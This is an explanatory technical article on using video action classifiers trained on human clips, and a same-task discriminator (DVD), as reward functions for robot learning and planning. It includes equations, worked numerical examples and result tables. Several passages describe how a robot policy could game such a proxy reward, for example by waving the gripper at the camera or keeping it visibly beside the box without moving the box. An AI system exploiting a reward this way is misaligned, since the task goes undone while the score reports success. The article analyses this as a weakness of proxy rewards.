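# Human action-recognition classifiers as task rewards for robots

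## Action recognition, rewards and the gap between human and robot video

An action classifier is a model that takes a short video and scores each action in a fixed list. Computer vision researchers build these models to recognise what people are doing, such as pouring water, folding a towel or pushing a cup across a table. Around 2020, roboticists began using the same models to evaluate robots. They record a robot attempting a task, pass the clip to a classifier trained on videos of people, and use the score for the intended action to measure how well the robot did.

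A robot needs a measure like this to learn by trial and error or to choose between plans. A rule that assigns a number to a robot's behaviour is called a reward function, and the robot uses learning or planning to raise that number.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

If the task is to push a cup from left to right in a simulator, the programmer can read the cup's coordinates and write the reward in one line of code, as the cup's final horizontal position minus its starting position. A real robot with only a camera has to work from frames. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of which is the cup's position. The programmer could write a cup detector and a rule that turns detections into distances, but the detector may fail on an unfamiliar cup or when the gripper hides the cup. A later task may also require a different measure. For tearing a sheet of paper,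 for example, position is not the right quantity to track.

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, argue that a general-purpose robot needs a reward that works across environments, tasks and objects and depends only on the robot's own sensors. They also point out that a single frame often doesn't show whether a robot has completed a task. For example, whether it has moved two objects apart depends on how close together they were at the start. Their reward therefore scores a sequence of frames, which is also what an action classifier takes as input.

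The alternative to writing the reward is learning it from examples, but robot examples are hard to collect. Someone has to supervise the robot, keep it from damaging things and put the objects back after each attempt. Eze and Crick (2024), in *Learning by Watching*, a review of robot learning from video, add that laboratories usually collect robot data in controlled settings, so even the large datasets represent the wider world poorly. Videos of people are plentiful and come from many kinds of homes and workplaces. Many are also labeled with the action, because computer vision researchers needed the labels for their own research. This saves roboticists most of the work, since two clips with the same label show the same task, however different they look.

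### From frames to logits

An action classifier takes a handful of frames as input. In a typical arrangement, *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) uses 16 frames, taking every second frame of a clip that runs at 12 frames per second, so the input covers about two and a half seconds. A video encoder, which is a neural network, processes the frames together and turns them into lists of numbers that summarise their content and motion. Some encoders use three-dimensional convolutions, small filters that slide across height, width and time. Most recent ones are transformers, which cut the video into patches and combine information between them. A small final module, often called a probe, then condenses the encoder's output into one raw number per action, called a logit. For a longer video, the system can sample several clips and average their logits, as Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026)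 did in *V-JEPA 2.1*.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for action $k$, $K$ is the number of actions on the list, and $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to action $k$. Suppose there are only three actions, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

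A class score is the number a classifier gives to one action, either a logit or a probability. The choice between the two matters more for a reward than for recognition. The probability of "pushing" can rise because the clip looks more like pushing or because it looks less like "pulling". The probabilities also sum to one whatever the clip shows, so a clip of a robot arm hovering over an empty table still has all its probability spread over human actions unless the classifier has a "none of these" class.

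### The Something-Something dataset

The early robot work took its videos and labels from a dataset called Something-Something, which Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They began with the labels, whereas the usual method at the time was to gather clips from the web and then pay people to label them. They wrote 174 caption templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and asked crowd workers to act them out on camera. Each worker chose the objects, recorded a clip of two to six seconds, and typed the objects' names into the slots.

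The first version held 108,499 clips. Version 2 has 220,847 clips from more than 1,300 people, according to Qualcomm's download page, *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset*. Like the first version, it has 174 labels, including "Pushing something from left to right", "Turning something upside down" and "Covering something with something". Five crowd workers checked each clip against its description, and the dataset includes only clips on which all five agreed. A separate annotation names 30,408 different objects, but the class labels replace these names with "something". A clip of someone pushing a cup and a clip of someone pushing a shoe therefore share a label, and a classifier has to rely on what the two have in common to label both correctly.

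Goyal and colleagues also grouped similar templates, such as putting something on top of something, next to it, or behind it. They encouraged workers to film every action in a group with the same objects, and some groups include a pretended version of the action. They worried that a network would otherwise identify the action from incidental clues such as hand position, overall speed or camera shake.

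Labels of this sort suit robot manipulation much better than the labels in most action datasets, which name sports, hobbies and activities such as "getting out of a car". *PKS^4* (2026) puts Kinetics-400, a standard example, at about 240,000 training videos from YouTube in 400 categories of everyday action. In datasets of that kind the scene often reveals the action, as a swimming pool suggests swimming. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) also draws this contrast with Something-Something. A score that rests on the scene is nearly useless as a reward, because the robot's table looks much the same at the start of every attempt. A good attempt and a bad one would get about the same score, and the robot would have nothing to learn from. "Pushing something from left to right" names a movement and its result, and the first frame cannot reveal either.

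Accuracy figures support this. Mur-Labadia and colleagues left several large encoders unchanged and trained only a probe on top. The percentages are the share of clips whose top-scoring label was correct.

| Frozen encoder | What it learned from | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | still images with text | 87.3% | 49.9% |
| DINOv2 | still images | 83.6% | 50.7% |
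| InternVideo2 (1B) | video with text | 89.4% | 69.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | video and images, no text | 87.7% | 77.7% |

The image models roughly match the video models on Kinetics but score at least 19 points lower on Something-Something. *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same split for a SigLIP2 model, which scored 85.6% on Kinetics and 47.9% on Something-Something.

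The gap probably overstates how much a video encoder adds. The probe in the comparison by Mur-Labadia and colleagues does not itself encode the order of the frames, and without order a push to the right looks like a push to the left. DINOv3, another image model, reaches 70.1% in published results with a probe that does encode each frame's position in time. V-JEPA 2.1 also had an advantage because its unlabelled training videos included clips from Something-Something. And 50% is far above the 0.6% expected from random guessing, so appearance still reveals a good deal even here.

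In 2017, the first baseline that Goyal and colleagues ran on all 174 classes got 11.5% of clips right. *OmniVec2* (2025) reported 86.1% after fine-tuning, or further training on the dataset's own labels. Newer papers have not beaten that. Mur-Labadia and colleagues call their 77.7%, from March 2026, a new record, and *MV-JEPA* (2026), from November, reports 73.9% with a smaller frozen encoder. Qualcomm mentions test scores of up to 91% without saying which measure or which model. At the accuracy *OmniVec2* reports, a classifier still mislabels about one in seven clips of people.

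### Putting the number to work

In reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error. A policy, which is a rule that maps what the camera records to a movement, produces a rollout: one attempt from start to end. The reward function scores it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring movements become more likely. Then the robot tries again, often thousands of times. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

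$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the attempt. With a video classifier there may be only one reward, at the end, for the clip as a whole. The algorithm has no other information about what the task is. If waving the gripper in front of the lens scores higher than pushing the cup, the robot will learn to wave.

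Visual model predictive control plans each movement afresh, without a policy. It needs a video prediction model, which takes the current camera image and a proposed sequence of actions and generates the frames that would follow. In Chen and colleagues' system, the planner proposes many action sequences, the prediction model generates a short video for each, the reward function scores every video, and the robot executes the sequence with the highest score. They generated the proposals with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the few that score best, shifts the distribution it draws from towards those few, and repeats. After several rounds, the proposals cluster around movements that score well.

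The search requires scoring many candidates. Mur-Labadia and colleagues planned a real robot arm's movements with the cross-entropy method, although their model predicts an encoder's features instead of pixels and the goal is an image, not a named action. One setting drew 800 sequences in each of 10 rounds to plan a single step, and took 3 seconds. Another drew 300 sequences in each of 15 rounds to plan eight steps ahead, and took 14 seconds. Success at grasping a cup rose from 70% to 80%, which is one more task out of ten. A planner may therefore compute its reward thousands of times before the arm moves. Because it picks the highest score it finds, even one clip that the reward wrongly rates highly can do damage.

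### The visual domain gap

All the recognition accuracies above come from clips of people. A robot's clip differs from them in many ways at once. The visual domain gap is any difference in appearance between the training and robot videos. The camera may sit higher or further away, and the background may be a bare laboratory bench instead of a kitchen. In a simulator, the whole scene is computer graphics. In visual model predictive control, a prediction model generates the frames, which are often blurred.

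The embodiment gap is the part of the difference between human and robot video that comes from the robot having a different body and moving differently. A human clip shows a hand and forearm, while the robot's clip shows a metal gripper with two fingers. A person pushes a cup with the fingertips in half a second, but the robot may close its gripper and slowly nudge the cup with the gripper's side. In Chen and colleagues' mathematical model, the person and the robot share the same kind of observations (images) and the same reward for a given task, but they have different sets of possible actions, and their actions have different effects on the world. A given human movement may have no robot equivalent.

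The reward is meant to depend on what happens to the object, which can be identical in human and robot video, and not on who or what made it happen. Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this. The side clues that worried Goyal and colleagues, above all the position of the hand, are useful as long as every clip contains a hand. The labels can also depend on the camera. "From left to right" means left to right in the picture, so filming the same push from the far side of the table reverses its label.

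### Three ways from recognition to reward

The most direct method is to run the robot's clip through an action classifier and use the score for the named action as the reward. Concept2Robot, which learned from Something-Something labels, works this way. A same-task discriminator replaces the list of actions with a comparison. It takes a robot video and a human video and estimates the probability that they show the same task, as in Chen and colleagues' Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD). With embedding similarity, an encoder turns the robot's clip and either a written description or a human demonstration into vectors. The reward is how close the two vectors are, with no explicit judgment about the task.

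## The class score of an action classifier as the reward

In *Concept2Robot*, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) wanted to train one policy to produce the movement that carries out a written instruction, given the instruction and a picture of the scene. They wanted to do this without guiding a robot through each task by hand or writing a reward for each task. Training has two stages. First, a separate policy for each task learns by trial and error in a simulator, and its only reward is the score that a video classifier gives to the instructed action. Then a single policy learns to imitate all the separate ones.

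### From an instruction to a movement

The robot is a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Each attempt begins with one colour image of the table, 120 by 160 pixels. The policy is a neural network called the actor, which takes the image and the instruction as input. *Concept2Robot 2.0*, a University of Texas at Austin course report by Singh and Liao that builds on the original code, describes the actor's parts. ResNet18, an image network pretrained on photographs, reduces the image to 256 numbers. BERT, a language model, turns the instruction into 1,024 numbers, which a smaller network reduces to 128. The actor joins the two lists and passes them through a few more layers to compute its output.

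The output is a plan for the whole attempt. It contains a goal pose, which is where the gripper should end up: three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for the opening of the fingers. In the fuller version it also contains an extra force for each of 49 time steps, again with seven numbers per step, which makes 350 numbers in all. The equation of a damped spring turns them into motion:

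$$\ddot{y}(t) = k_p\,(g - y(t)) - k_d\,\dot{y}(t) + f(t)$$

Here $y$ is the gripper's current pose, $\dot{y}$ its velocity and $\ddot{y}$ its acceleration. The first term is the spring, which pulls the gripper towards the goal pose $g$ and pulls harder the further away the gripper is. The second term is a brake that grows with speed. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the strengths of the spring and the brake, and $f(t)$ is the extra force at time $t$.

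Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper has to travel 20 centimetres to the right, that $k_p$ is 25 and that $k_d$ is 10. The spring first accelerates it at 25 × 0.2 = 5 metres per second squared. As the gripper speeds up and the distance shrinks, the brake comes to outweigh the spring. The gripper then slows down, covering 96% of the distance in the first second and reaching the goal without overshooting. With a goal pose alone, it moves roughly straight to the goal. The forces let the actor bend that path or change its timing, for example to reach the far side of a box before pushing it.

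The robot executes the movement open-loop, meaning that it uses no new camera images once it has started. If the box slips off the gripper halfway, the arm carries on as planned. This would be a serious handicap in a kitchen, but it greatly simplifies learning because the actor makes only one decision per attempt.

### From the movement to a reward

The simulator runs the movement and renders it as a video, which goes to an action classifier trained only on Something-Something's clips of people. The classifier returns 174 scores, one for each label. The reward is the score for the action in the instruction, and the learning algorithm ignores the other 173:

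$$r = c_k\big(v(s, a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the starting image with the instruction, $a$ is the actor's output, $v(s,a)$ is the video of the resulting attempt, and $c_k$ is the class score for the instructed action $k$.

Singh and Liao call the class score the classifier's confidence, and Chen and colleagues, who later compared this reward with their own, call it the classification score. Neither term makes clear whether it is a logit or a probability, and the choice would affect what the robot learns. If it is a probability, the robot has little left to gain once an attempt scores 0.95, because the score cannot exceed 1. If it is a logit, which has no upper limit, the robot can keep exaggerating whatever raises the score long after the task is done.

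Chen and colleagues reused the classifier's video encoder, a stack of three-dimensional convolutions. Most of its filters cover three frames and a three-by-three square of cells. Five layers each halve the picture's height and width, so a picture 120 pixels wide shrinks to a grid about four cells wide. No layer skips frames, so the encoder keeps full resolution in time. This suits labels that differ mainly in movement, but it is probably less good for deciding whether a box has stopped behind a bottle or just beside it.

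The labels are another limit because they replace every object's name with "something". In a scene with a box and a book, the score for "dropping something onto something" doesn't specify which object should end up on top. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, trained policies with this reward and with their own, which uses the objects' names. Their reward led to notably better results at dropping a box onto a book, and they suggest the generic labels as one reason.

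### Learning from one number per attempt

In Concept2Robot's first stage, the actor receives one image and one instruction, outputs one long list of numbers, and gets one reward. The next attempt starts afresh. This is a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler picks a machine, sees the payout and picks again. "Contextual" means that some information, here the image and instruction, is available before each choice. In most reinforcement learning problems, each action changes the scene in which the robot takes the next one, so the algorithm also has to work out which of many actions led to a good result.

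Shao and colleagues trained the policies with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a method for actions made of continuous numbers. It adds a second network, the critic, which takes the starting image, the instruction and a proposed movement, and predicts the reward. Its prediction is written $Q(s,a)$. Singh and Liao give the two losses, which training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \lVert r - Q(s,a) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{actor}} = -Q\big(s, \pi(s)\big)$$

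The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the attempt's class score. The class score is the whole target because each attempt in a bandit problem is a single step. In a task with many steps, the target would also include the predicted value of the steps that follow.

The actor's loss is the negative of the critic's predicted reward for the actor's own movement $\pi(s)$, so reducing the loss raises the predicted reward. The actor learns from the reward through the critic because the class score is hard to differentiate through the simulator's collisions and rendering. The critic is an ordinary neural network, so its prediction can be differentiated with respect to the 350 numbers, which gives a direction in which to change each one. The algorithm holds the critic's weights fixed during this step. Otherwise it could reduce the actor's loss by making the critic predict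 higher rewards for everything.

In Singh and Liao's version, the robot makes its first 1,000 attempts with random movements and stores each attempt with its score. From then on, the actor chooses the movements. After each new attempt, the algorithm draws 64 stored attempts at random and uses them to update the critic and then the actor.

An actor trained this way can settle on a movement that is only slightly better than similar ones. Shao and colleagues therefore combined DDPG with the cross-entropy method, the sampling search that Chen and colleagues used for planning. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the search starts from the actor's output and looks for a better movement nearby. The critic estimates the value of each candidate, so the search can compare many without simulating them, and the classifier has to score only the movement the robot makes.

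These savings introduce error because the critic only approximates the class score. The search may find a movement that the critic overrates, but running the movement produces the actual class score, which then corrects the critic. Nothing similar corrects the classifier. If it overrates a movement, the critic learns to predict the inflated score, and the actor learns to produce the movement.

The class score doesn't depend on this learning method. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each used it with visual model predictive control as a comparison for their own reward. In Yang and colleagues' version, the planner uses the score for the target action to choose among 300 random action sequences, each 60 steps long. Chen and colleagues expected the rewards to rank in the same order under either method.

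### A push from left to right, worked through

For the instruction "pushing something from left to right", the simulator puts a box on the table at a random position within set limits, and the camera takes the starting image. The actor returns a goal pose to the right of the box and 49 sets of forces that first bring the gripper down on the box's left side. The spring equation turns these into a path, the arm follows it, and the box slides across the picture. The simulator's frames then go to the classifier.

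In an invented example, the classifier gives the clip a logit of 6 for "pushing something from left to right", 5 for "pulling something from left to right", 4 for "pushing something with something" and 0 for each of the other 171 labels. The exponentials of the first three logits are about 403, 148 and 55, and the other 171 are 1 each, for a total of about 777. If the reward is the probability of the first label, the robot receives 403/777, or about 0.52. On another attempt from the same starting position, the gripper passes over the box without touching it, and the first three logits are 3, 2 and 1, with the rest still 0. The reward is then 20/201, or about 0.10.

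If the critic had predicted 0.30 for both movements, its losses would be (0.52 − 0.30)² = 0.048 and (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.040. Training would raise its prediction for the first movement and lower it for the second. The actor's next update would then shift its output towards movements like the first. The algorithm does not use the position of the box at any point.

In the first attempt, the class with the second-highest score was "pulling from left to right". The object moves the same way in a push and a pull, and the main visible difference is which side the hand is on. So if the reward is a probability, the robot could raise it by keeping the gripper clearly visible on the left of the box, without moving the box any farther.

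### One policy from many

In the first stage, a policy is trained on a single task and receives the same sentence every time, so the language part of the network has no instructions to tell apart. The sentence becomes useful in the second stage, where the same image of a box and a book could come with an instruction to push, lift or drop, and the policy has to produce a different movement for each.

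Shao and colleagues trained this multi-task policy by imitation learning, with the single-task policies as teachers. For a given scene and instruction, the matching teacher supplies a movement, and the multi-task policy learns to reproduce it. This replaces trial and error across 78 tasks with supervised learning. However, the multi-task policy also learns the teachers' mistakes, including any movement that scores well without completing the task.

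The final policy learned a large share of the 78 tasks, judging by Shao and colleagues' tests. They also show examples of it carrying out new instructions that resembled those in training. BERT probably helps with these new instructions, since it tends to turn sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

### Why success needed a separate test

None of those results can be inferred from the class score. Because the policy was trained to raise that score, a high final value would show only that the optimisation had worked. Singh and Liao call the score a proxy that may not directly reflect how well a policy does its task, and explain that this is why Shao and colleagues wrote a success test for every task by hand. For example, an attempt at "putting something behind something" passes if the robot has moved the object in its gripper behind the stationary one. Shao and colleagues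 reported the average success rate over 100 attempts.

Such tests are easy to write in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. The researchers train the policy with the classifier instead because they want a method that works where no such test exists. The policy learns from video alone, and the researchers use the stored positions only to check the outcome.

Even in a simulator, a pass-or-fail test can be hard to learn from, because a robot that has never passed gets zero for both a near miss and an unrelated motion. A class score can differ between the two. Yang and colleagues trained policies on 68 of the Concept2Robot tasks and found that their own graded reward often matched or beat hand-written rewards. They think this is because it gives credit for near-successes. That explanation would apply to the class score only if better attempts reliably scored higher. The classifier's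 training doesn't ensure this, because the network is trained to distinguish between actions and never to rank two attempts at the same action.

A hand-written test can also fail to match the instruction. In another simulator, Yang and colleagues counted an attempt to push a cup from left to right as a success if the cup moved at least 0.05 units in that direction. A robot that reached over and pulled the cup to the right would also pass. The classifier at least has separate labels for pushing and pulling.

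### A rerun with different image encoders

Singh and Liao repeated the first stage for four of the tasks. They kept the original classifier, and therefore the same reward, but replaced the image encoder in the actor and critic. The replacements were ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18; VirTex, a ResNet50 pretrained by writing captions for photographs; and CLIP, which was pretrained to match pictures with texts and also replaced BERT. They trained each model for 10,000 attempts, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. They write that the original policies usually trained for 100,000 attempts over several weeks.

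The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed the hand-written tests. "Goal" means the actor produced only the seven numbers of the goal pose, and "goal + forces" means it produced all 350.

| Encoder and output | Trained by | Moving closer | Putting behind | Pushing left to right | Pulling left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, goal | Shao and colleagues | 87 | 43 | 92 | 89 |
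| ResNet18, goal + forces | Shao and colleagues | 88 | 51 | 95 | 88 |
| ResNet50, goal | Singh and Liao | 62.8 | – | – | – |
| VirTex, goal | Singh and Liao | 67.6 | – | – | – |
| ResNet50, goal + forces | Singh and Liao | 49 | 55.6 | 98.6 | 100 |
| VirTex, goal + forces | Singh and Liao | 64 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| CLIP, goal + forces | Singh and Liao | 74.8 | 63.2 | 99.8 | 99 |

Singh and Liao copied the ResNet18 figures from the original paper instead of training that version themselves. Their own rows differ from the copied ones in both the encoder and the amount of training, so we can't tell from the table how much the encoder alone contributed. Some of the gaps are also small. The original figure of 51% for putting one object behind another comes from 100 attempts, so its standard error is about 5 points, and ResNet50's lead of 4.6 points could be chance.

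The two sideways movements are clearly easy to learn with this reward. ResNet50 and CLIP succeed at them almost every time with a tenth of the usual training. Tasks that depend on the relative position of two objects go less well. Every model gets the same reward, so the spread among Singh and Liao's own rows must come from the learner, including chance variation between training runs. Some failures to put one object behind another may therefore come from the policy network rather than the classifier.

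In the original results, the forces change the success rate by only −1 to +8 points, so a good goal pose accounts for most of the success. With only 10,000 attempts they lower it, and ResNet50's success rate at moving one object closer to another falls from 62.8% to 49%. Singh and Liao suspect that 350 numbers take longer to learn than seven.

They also used the hand-written tests to choose which version of a policy to keep, not just to produce the final marks. After every 1,000 training attempts they ran 100 validation attempts, and at the end they kept the version with the highest success rate. A robot with only a class score couldn't choose its best version that way. If a policy's score kept rising late in training while its success rate fell, this selection would discard the later version, and the table wouldn't show the problem.

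### Letting the classifier only name the task

The more recent *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (Canh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the action classifier to identify what a person is doing in a demonstration, and doesn't apply it to the robot's video. The robot is then trained with a conventional reward.

Their classifier sorts clips into ten actions. It is an image network with a temporal shift module, which mixes information between neighbouring frames. A second branch finds the objects the hand interacts with, selects sharp, unobstructed views of them, and passes these to a vision-language model (trained on images together with text), which names the objects. The system joins the action and the object names into a short command such as "place apple on plate".

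A separate policy then learns to carry out the commands in simulation. Its reward contains no class score. Canh and colleagues wrote it by hand, as a weighted sum of three terms for progress minus six penalties:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_t^i - \sum_j w_j\, c_t^j$$

One progress term rewards the gripper for approaching the object at a suitable angle, and another rewards the object for moving in the direction of its target. The largest one applies once the gripper has made contact. If $d$ is the distance from the object to its target, it equals

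$$2\,e^{-d/\lambda_3} + 3\,e^{-d/\lambda_4}$$

with $\lambda_3$ much larger than $\lambda_4$. The first part rises gradually from far away and gives the robot a direction to follow. The second is close to zero until the object has nearly arrived, and then climbs steeply, which rewards precision. The penalties cover collisions, jerky movements, tilting the gripper or the object, leaving the workspace and running out of time.

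The robot receives this reward at each of up to 100 steps, so the task is no longer a bandit problem. The learning method, TD3, builds on DDPG. It trains two critics to predict the reward of the current step plus the discounted value of what follows, and uses the lower prediction because a single critic tends to overestimate. Training took 35,000 attempts, or about 3.5 million steps, and roughly 24 hours.

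With a tolerance of one centimetre, the simulated robot succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, 70% at picking up, 90% at moving and 90% at putting down, an average of 87.5%. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten trials. The success rate for putting down drops from 90% to 70% when the tolerance is relaxed from two centimetres to three, which must be chance because a looser test is easier to pass. On a real arm, the system reached the object in ten out of ten trials and picked it up in eight. However, a motion-planning program carried out the commands in these trials, so they tested the video understanding and not the learned policy.

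This task is much easier for the classifier than the one in Concept2Robot. The classifier is applied only to videos of people, like those in its training set, and no learning algorithm searches for clips that it misclassifies. It still makes mistakes, with an accuracy of 90% on the benchmark's test clips and 71% on 135 clips that Canh and colleagues filmed. But a mistake produces a wrong command in plain words, which a person can spot before the robot moves.

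In exchange, Canh and colleagues had to write a reward formula by hand, which Shao and colleagues set out to avoid. The formula takes the coordinates of the object and its target as inputs and covers four actions. Canh and colleagues leave pouring, stirring and folding to future work, and a sum of distances like theirs would be hard to adapt to a folded cloth. A class-score reward for folding needs no new formula, because "Folding something" is already one of the 174 labels in Something-Something.

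## A discriminator that judges whether two clips show the same task

An action classifier can score only the actions it has labels for. Something-Something has a label for folding but none for buttoning a shirt, so a robot learning to button shirts would need a new label, new clips and a retrained classifier. Chen and colleagues avoided this with their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), which estimates the probability that two clips show the same task. A person supplies a video of someone doing the task, and the reward for a rollout is the estimated probability that the rollout and the video match.

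### Training on three clips at a time

DVD trains on labelled human clips from Something-Something, which cover a handful of tasks, and on a much smaller set of robot clips with the same labels. The main experiments use 120 robot clips per task. The example command on Chen and colleagues' code page trains on human clips of six tasks and robot clips of three of them.

Each training step draws three clips. The first is the anchor, for example a robot closing a drawer. The second has the same label, perhaps a person closing a laptop. The third has a different label, such as a person pushing a mug. Each clip comes from the robot pool with probability 0.5 and from the human pool otherwise.

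The Concept2Robot classifier's video encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues kept it frozen, so DVD's training doesn't change it. Only a small network on top learns. It takes the lists for two clips and outputs the probability of a match:

$$R_\theta(x, x') = f_\theta\big(h(x), h(x')\big)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen encoder, $f_\theta$ is the small network and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The loss is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, summed over the two comparisons with the anchor:

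$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log R_\theta(x, x^{+}) + \log\big(1 - R_\theta(x, x^{-})\big)\Big]$$

The anchor is $x$, the clip of the same task is $x^{+}$ and the clip of a different task is $x^{-}$. In an invented example, the network gives the drawer and laptop clips a match probability of 0.8, and the drawer and mug clips 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.8 − ln(1 − 0.3) = 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. Training adjusts the weights to raise the 0.8 and lower the 0.3. A network that outputs 0.5 for every pair would have a loss of 1.39.

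The paper prints this formula without the minus sign but describes training as minimising it. Minimising the formula as printed would train the discriminator to judge matching clips as different, and vice versa.

### Why mixed pairs reduce the effect of appearance

A coin toss decides whether each clip in a pair comes from the human pool or the robot pool. For tasks with clips in both pools, half of the matching pairs combine a person and a robot, and so do half of the mismatched pairs, so knowing which clips show a robot doesn't help the network answer. If most matching pairs came from a single pool and most mismatched pairs combined the two, the network could get most answers right by checking whether only one clip contains a gripper.

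A Something-Something label has about 1,270 clips on average, compared with 120 robot clips for a task. If training drew clips from the combined pool without the coin toss, only about one matching pair in six would contain both a person and a robot.

The background in the robot clips doesn't help the network much either, because the simulated table holds the same drawer, faucet, cup and coffee machine in every task. To tell a robot closing the drawer from one pushing the cup, the network has to use what moves.

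Training changes only the small network. If the frozen encoder gives very different numbers for a hand and a gripper closing the same drawer, the small network has to learn from the few tasks that have robot clips which differences to ignore. Chen and colleagues also tested whether what it learns carries over to other tasks.

### A demonstration instead of a list

DVD takes two clips as input, one of which specifies the task, and has a single output. It can therefore, in principle, provide a reward for any task that someone can film.

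A demonstration also contains more detail than a label. A video of someone pushing a mug shows which object the person pushed, how far and how fast. But DVD trains its network to disregard most of this detail, because the training labels don't include it. A clip of someone pushing a shoe counts as a perfect match for the mug video.

*Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev, 2023) reports this problem in a simulated kitchen with several things to open. Its system, ViP, selects a robot skill by comparing a human clip with recorded robot videos. ViP also learns this comparison from Something-Something labels, but it measures the similarity of two vectors instead of using a discriminator. When the human clip showed someone opening a microwave, the robot opened its own microwave in 6.6% of attempts from one of the two cameras, compared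 with 8.5% when a recorded skill was picked at random. The robot often opened the wrong thing, which Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute to the labels grouping all clips of opening something together.

### From a match score to a movement

DVD supplies the score for visual model predictive control. The planner samples 100 action sequences, and DVD compares the predicted video of each with the human clip. The robot carries out one of the highest-scoring sequences, then plans again from a new image.

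The prediction model needs no task labels, because it only has to learn what the camera will show after a given movement. Chen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 episodes of random movement.

The planner can refine its proposals with the cross-entropy method, but the example command for the simulated scenes sets the number of rounds to zero, so the 100 sequences are random. In the simulated tests, the robot picked one of the five top-scoring sequences at random instead of always executing the best. This leads to slightly worse choices when the scores are right, but one badly overrated video causes a wrong movement only about a fifth of the time.

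In tests by Chane-Sane and colleagues, random movement alone completed DVD's three simulated tasks in 22.8% of attempts. A batch of 100 random sequences therefore probably contains plenty of useful ones, and the experiment mainly tests whether the reward can pick out those sequences.

### Results when the scene changes

The three tasks were closing the drawer, pushing the cup away from the camera and turning the faucet to the right. Chen and colleagues tested them in the original scene and three altered versions. The first version had new colours, the second added a new camera position, and the third added a new arrangement of objects to those changes. They ran three sets of 100 trials.

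Training DVD on human clips as well as the robot clips raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with training on the robot clips alone. Stanford AI Lab's *Reward Isn't Free*, a blog post about the work, gives a similar figure for the scenes DVD had not seen.

Chane-Sane and colleagues list DVD's success rate in each scene. They also reran Chen and colleagues' code using only pairs of human clips, so the discriminator's training data included no robot clips. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

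| Reward | Original scene | New colours | + new camera | + new layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 25.6 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| DVD, human clips only | 43.0 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 36.8 |
| DVD, human and robot clips | 65.2 | 62.3 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.2 |

New colours make almost no difference. The new camera position lowers the full version's success rate by about 9 points, and the new layout lowers it by another 14. Part of this drop comes from the scenes being harder, since random movement also succeeds less often in the last one. But DVD's lead over random movement still shrinks, from about 40 points in the original scene to 21 in the hardest.

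In the three changed scenes, the full version averages 52%. A gain of about 20 points would put the robot-only version in the low thirties, close to the human-only version's average of 35%. Neither set of clips seems to be enough by itself, because the robot clips come from very few surroundings and the human clips, which come from many, contain no robot.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, DVD's robot clips came from the original scene and a rearranged version of it, so a change of layout may not have been entirely new to the discriminator. The reported spread of 0.7 to 4.1 points comes from repeating the evaluation, not from retraining the discriminator, so it reflects chance variation between trials but not how much the result depends on one particular training run.

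### Against the class score

In Chen and colleagues' tests, DVD did better than the Concept2Robot class score when both used the same planner. The two rewards share a video encoder, so the difference has to come from the layers on top of it and the data used to train those layers.

The training data probably matter a great deal. DVD was trained on robot clips of the target tasks, while the classifier was trained only on clips of people. When Chane-Sane and colleagues trained DVD without the robot clips, its advantage over random movement fell from 32 points to 14. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributes, which would require training both rewards on the same robot clips.

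A later study by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested both rewards with the same planner in the original scene, on tasks for which DVD had no robot clips. Only the version of DVD with the most human data beat the class score.

### How many robot clips DVD needs

Because robot clips take the most work to collect, Chen and colleagues cut them from 120 per task to 20. DVD's success rate in the four scenes fell only slightly.

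Pairing helps explain why so few robot clips are enough. A classifier would get 20 training examples from 20 clips of the robot doing a task. A discriminator can pair each of those clips with any of roughly 1,270 human clips of the same task, which makes about 25,000 mixed pairs. These pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 20 robot clips, but each robot clip appears with many different hands, objects and rooms.

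Going from 20 clips to none appears to hurt performance much more, judging by the 36.8% average for the human-only version. The network seems to need some examples of the robot's body but to gain little from additional ones.

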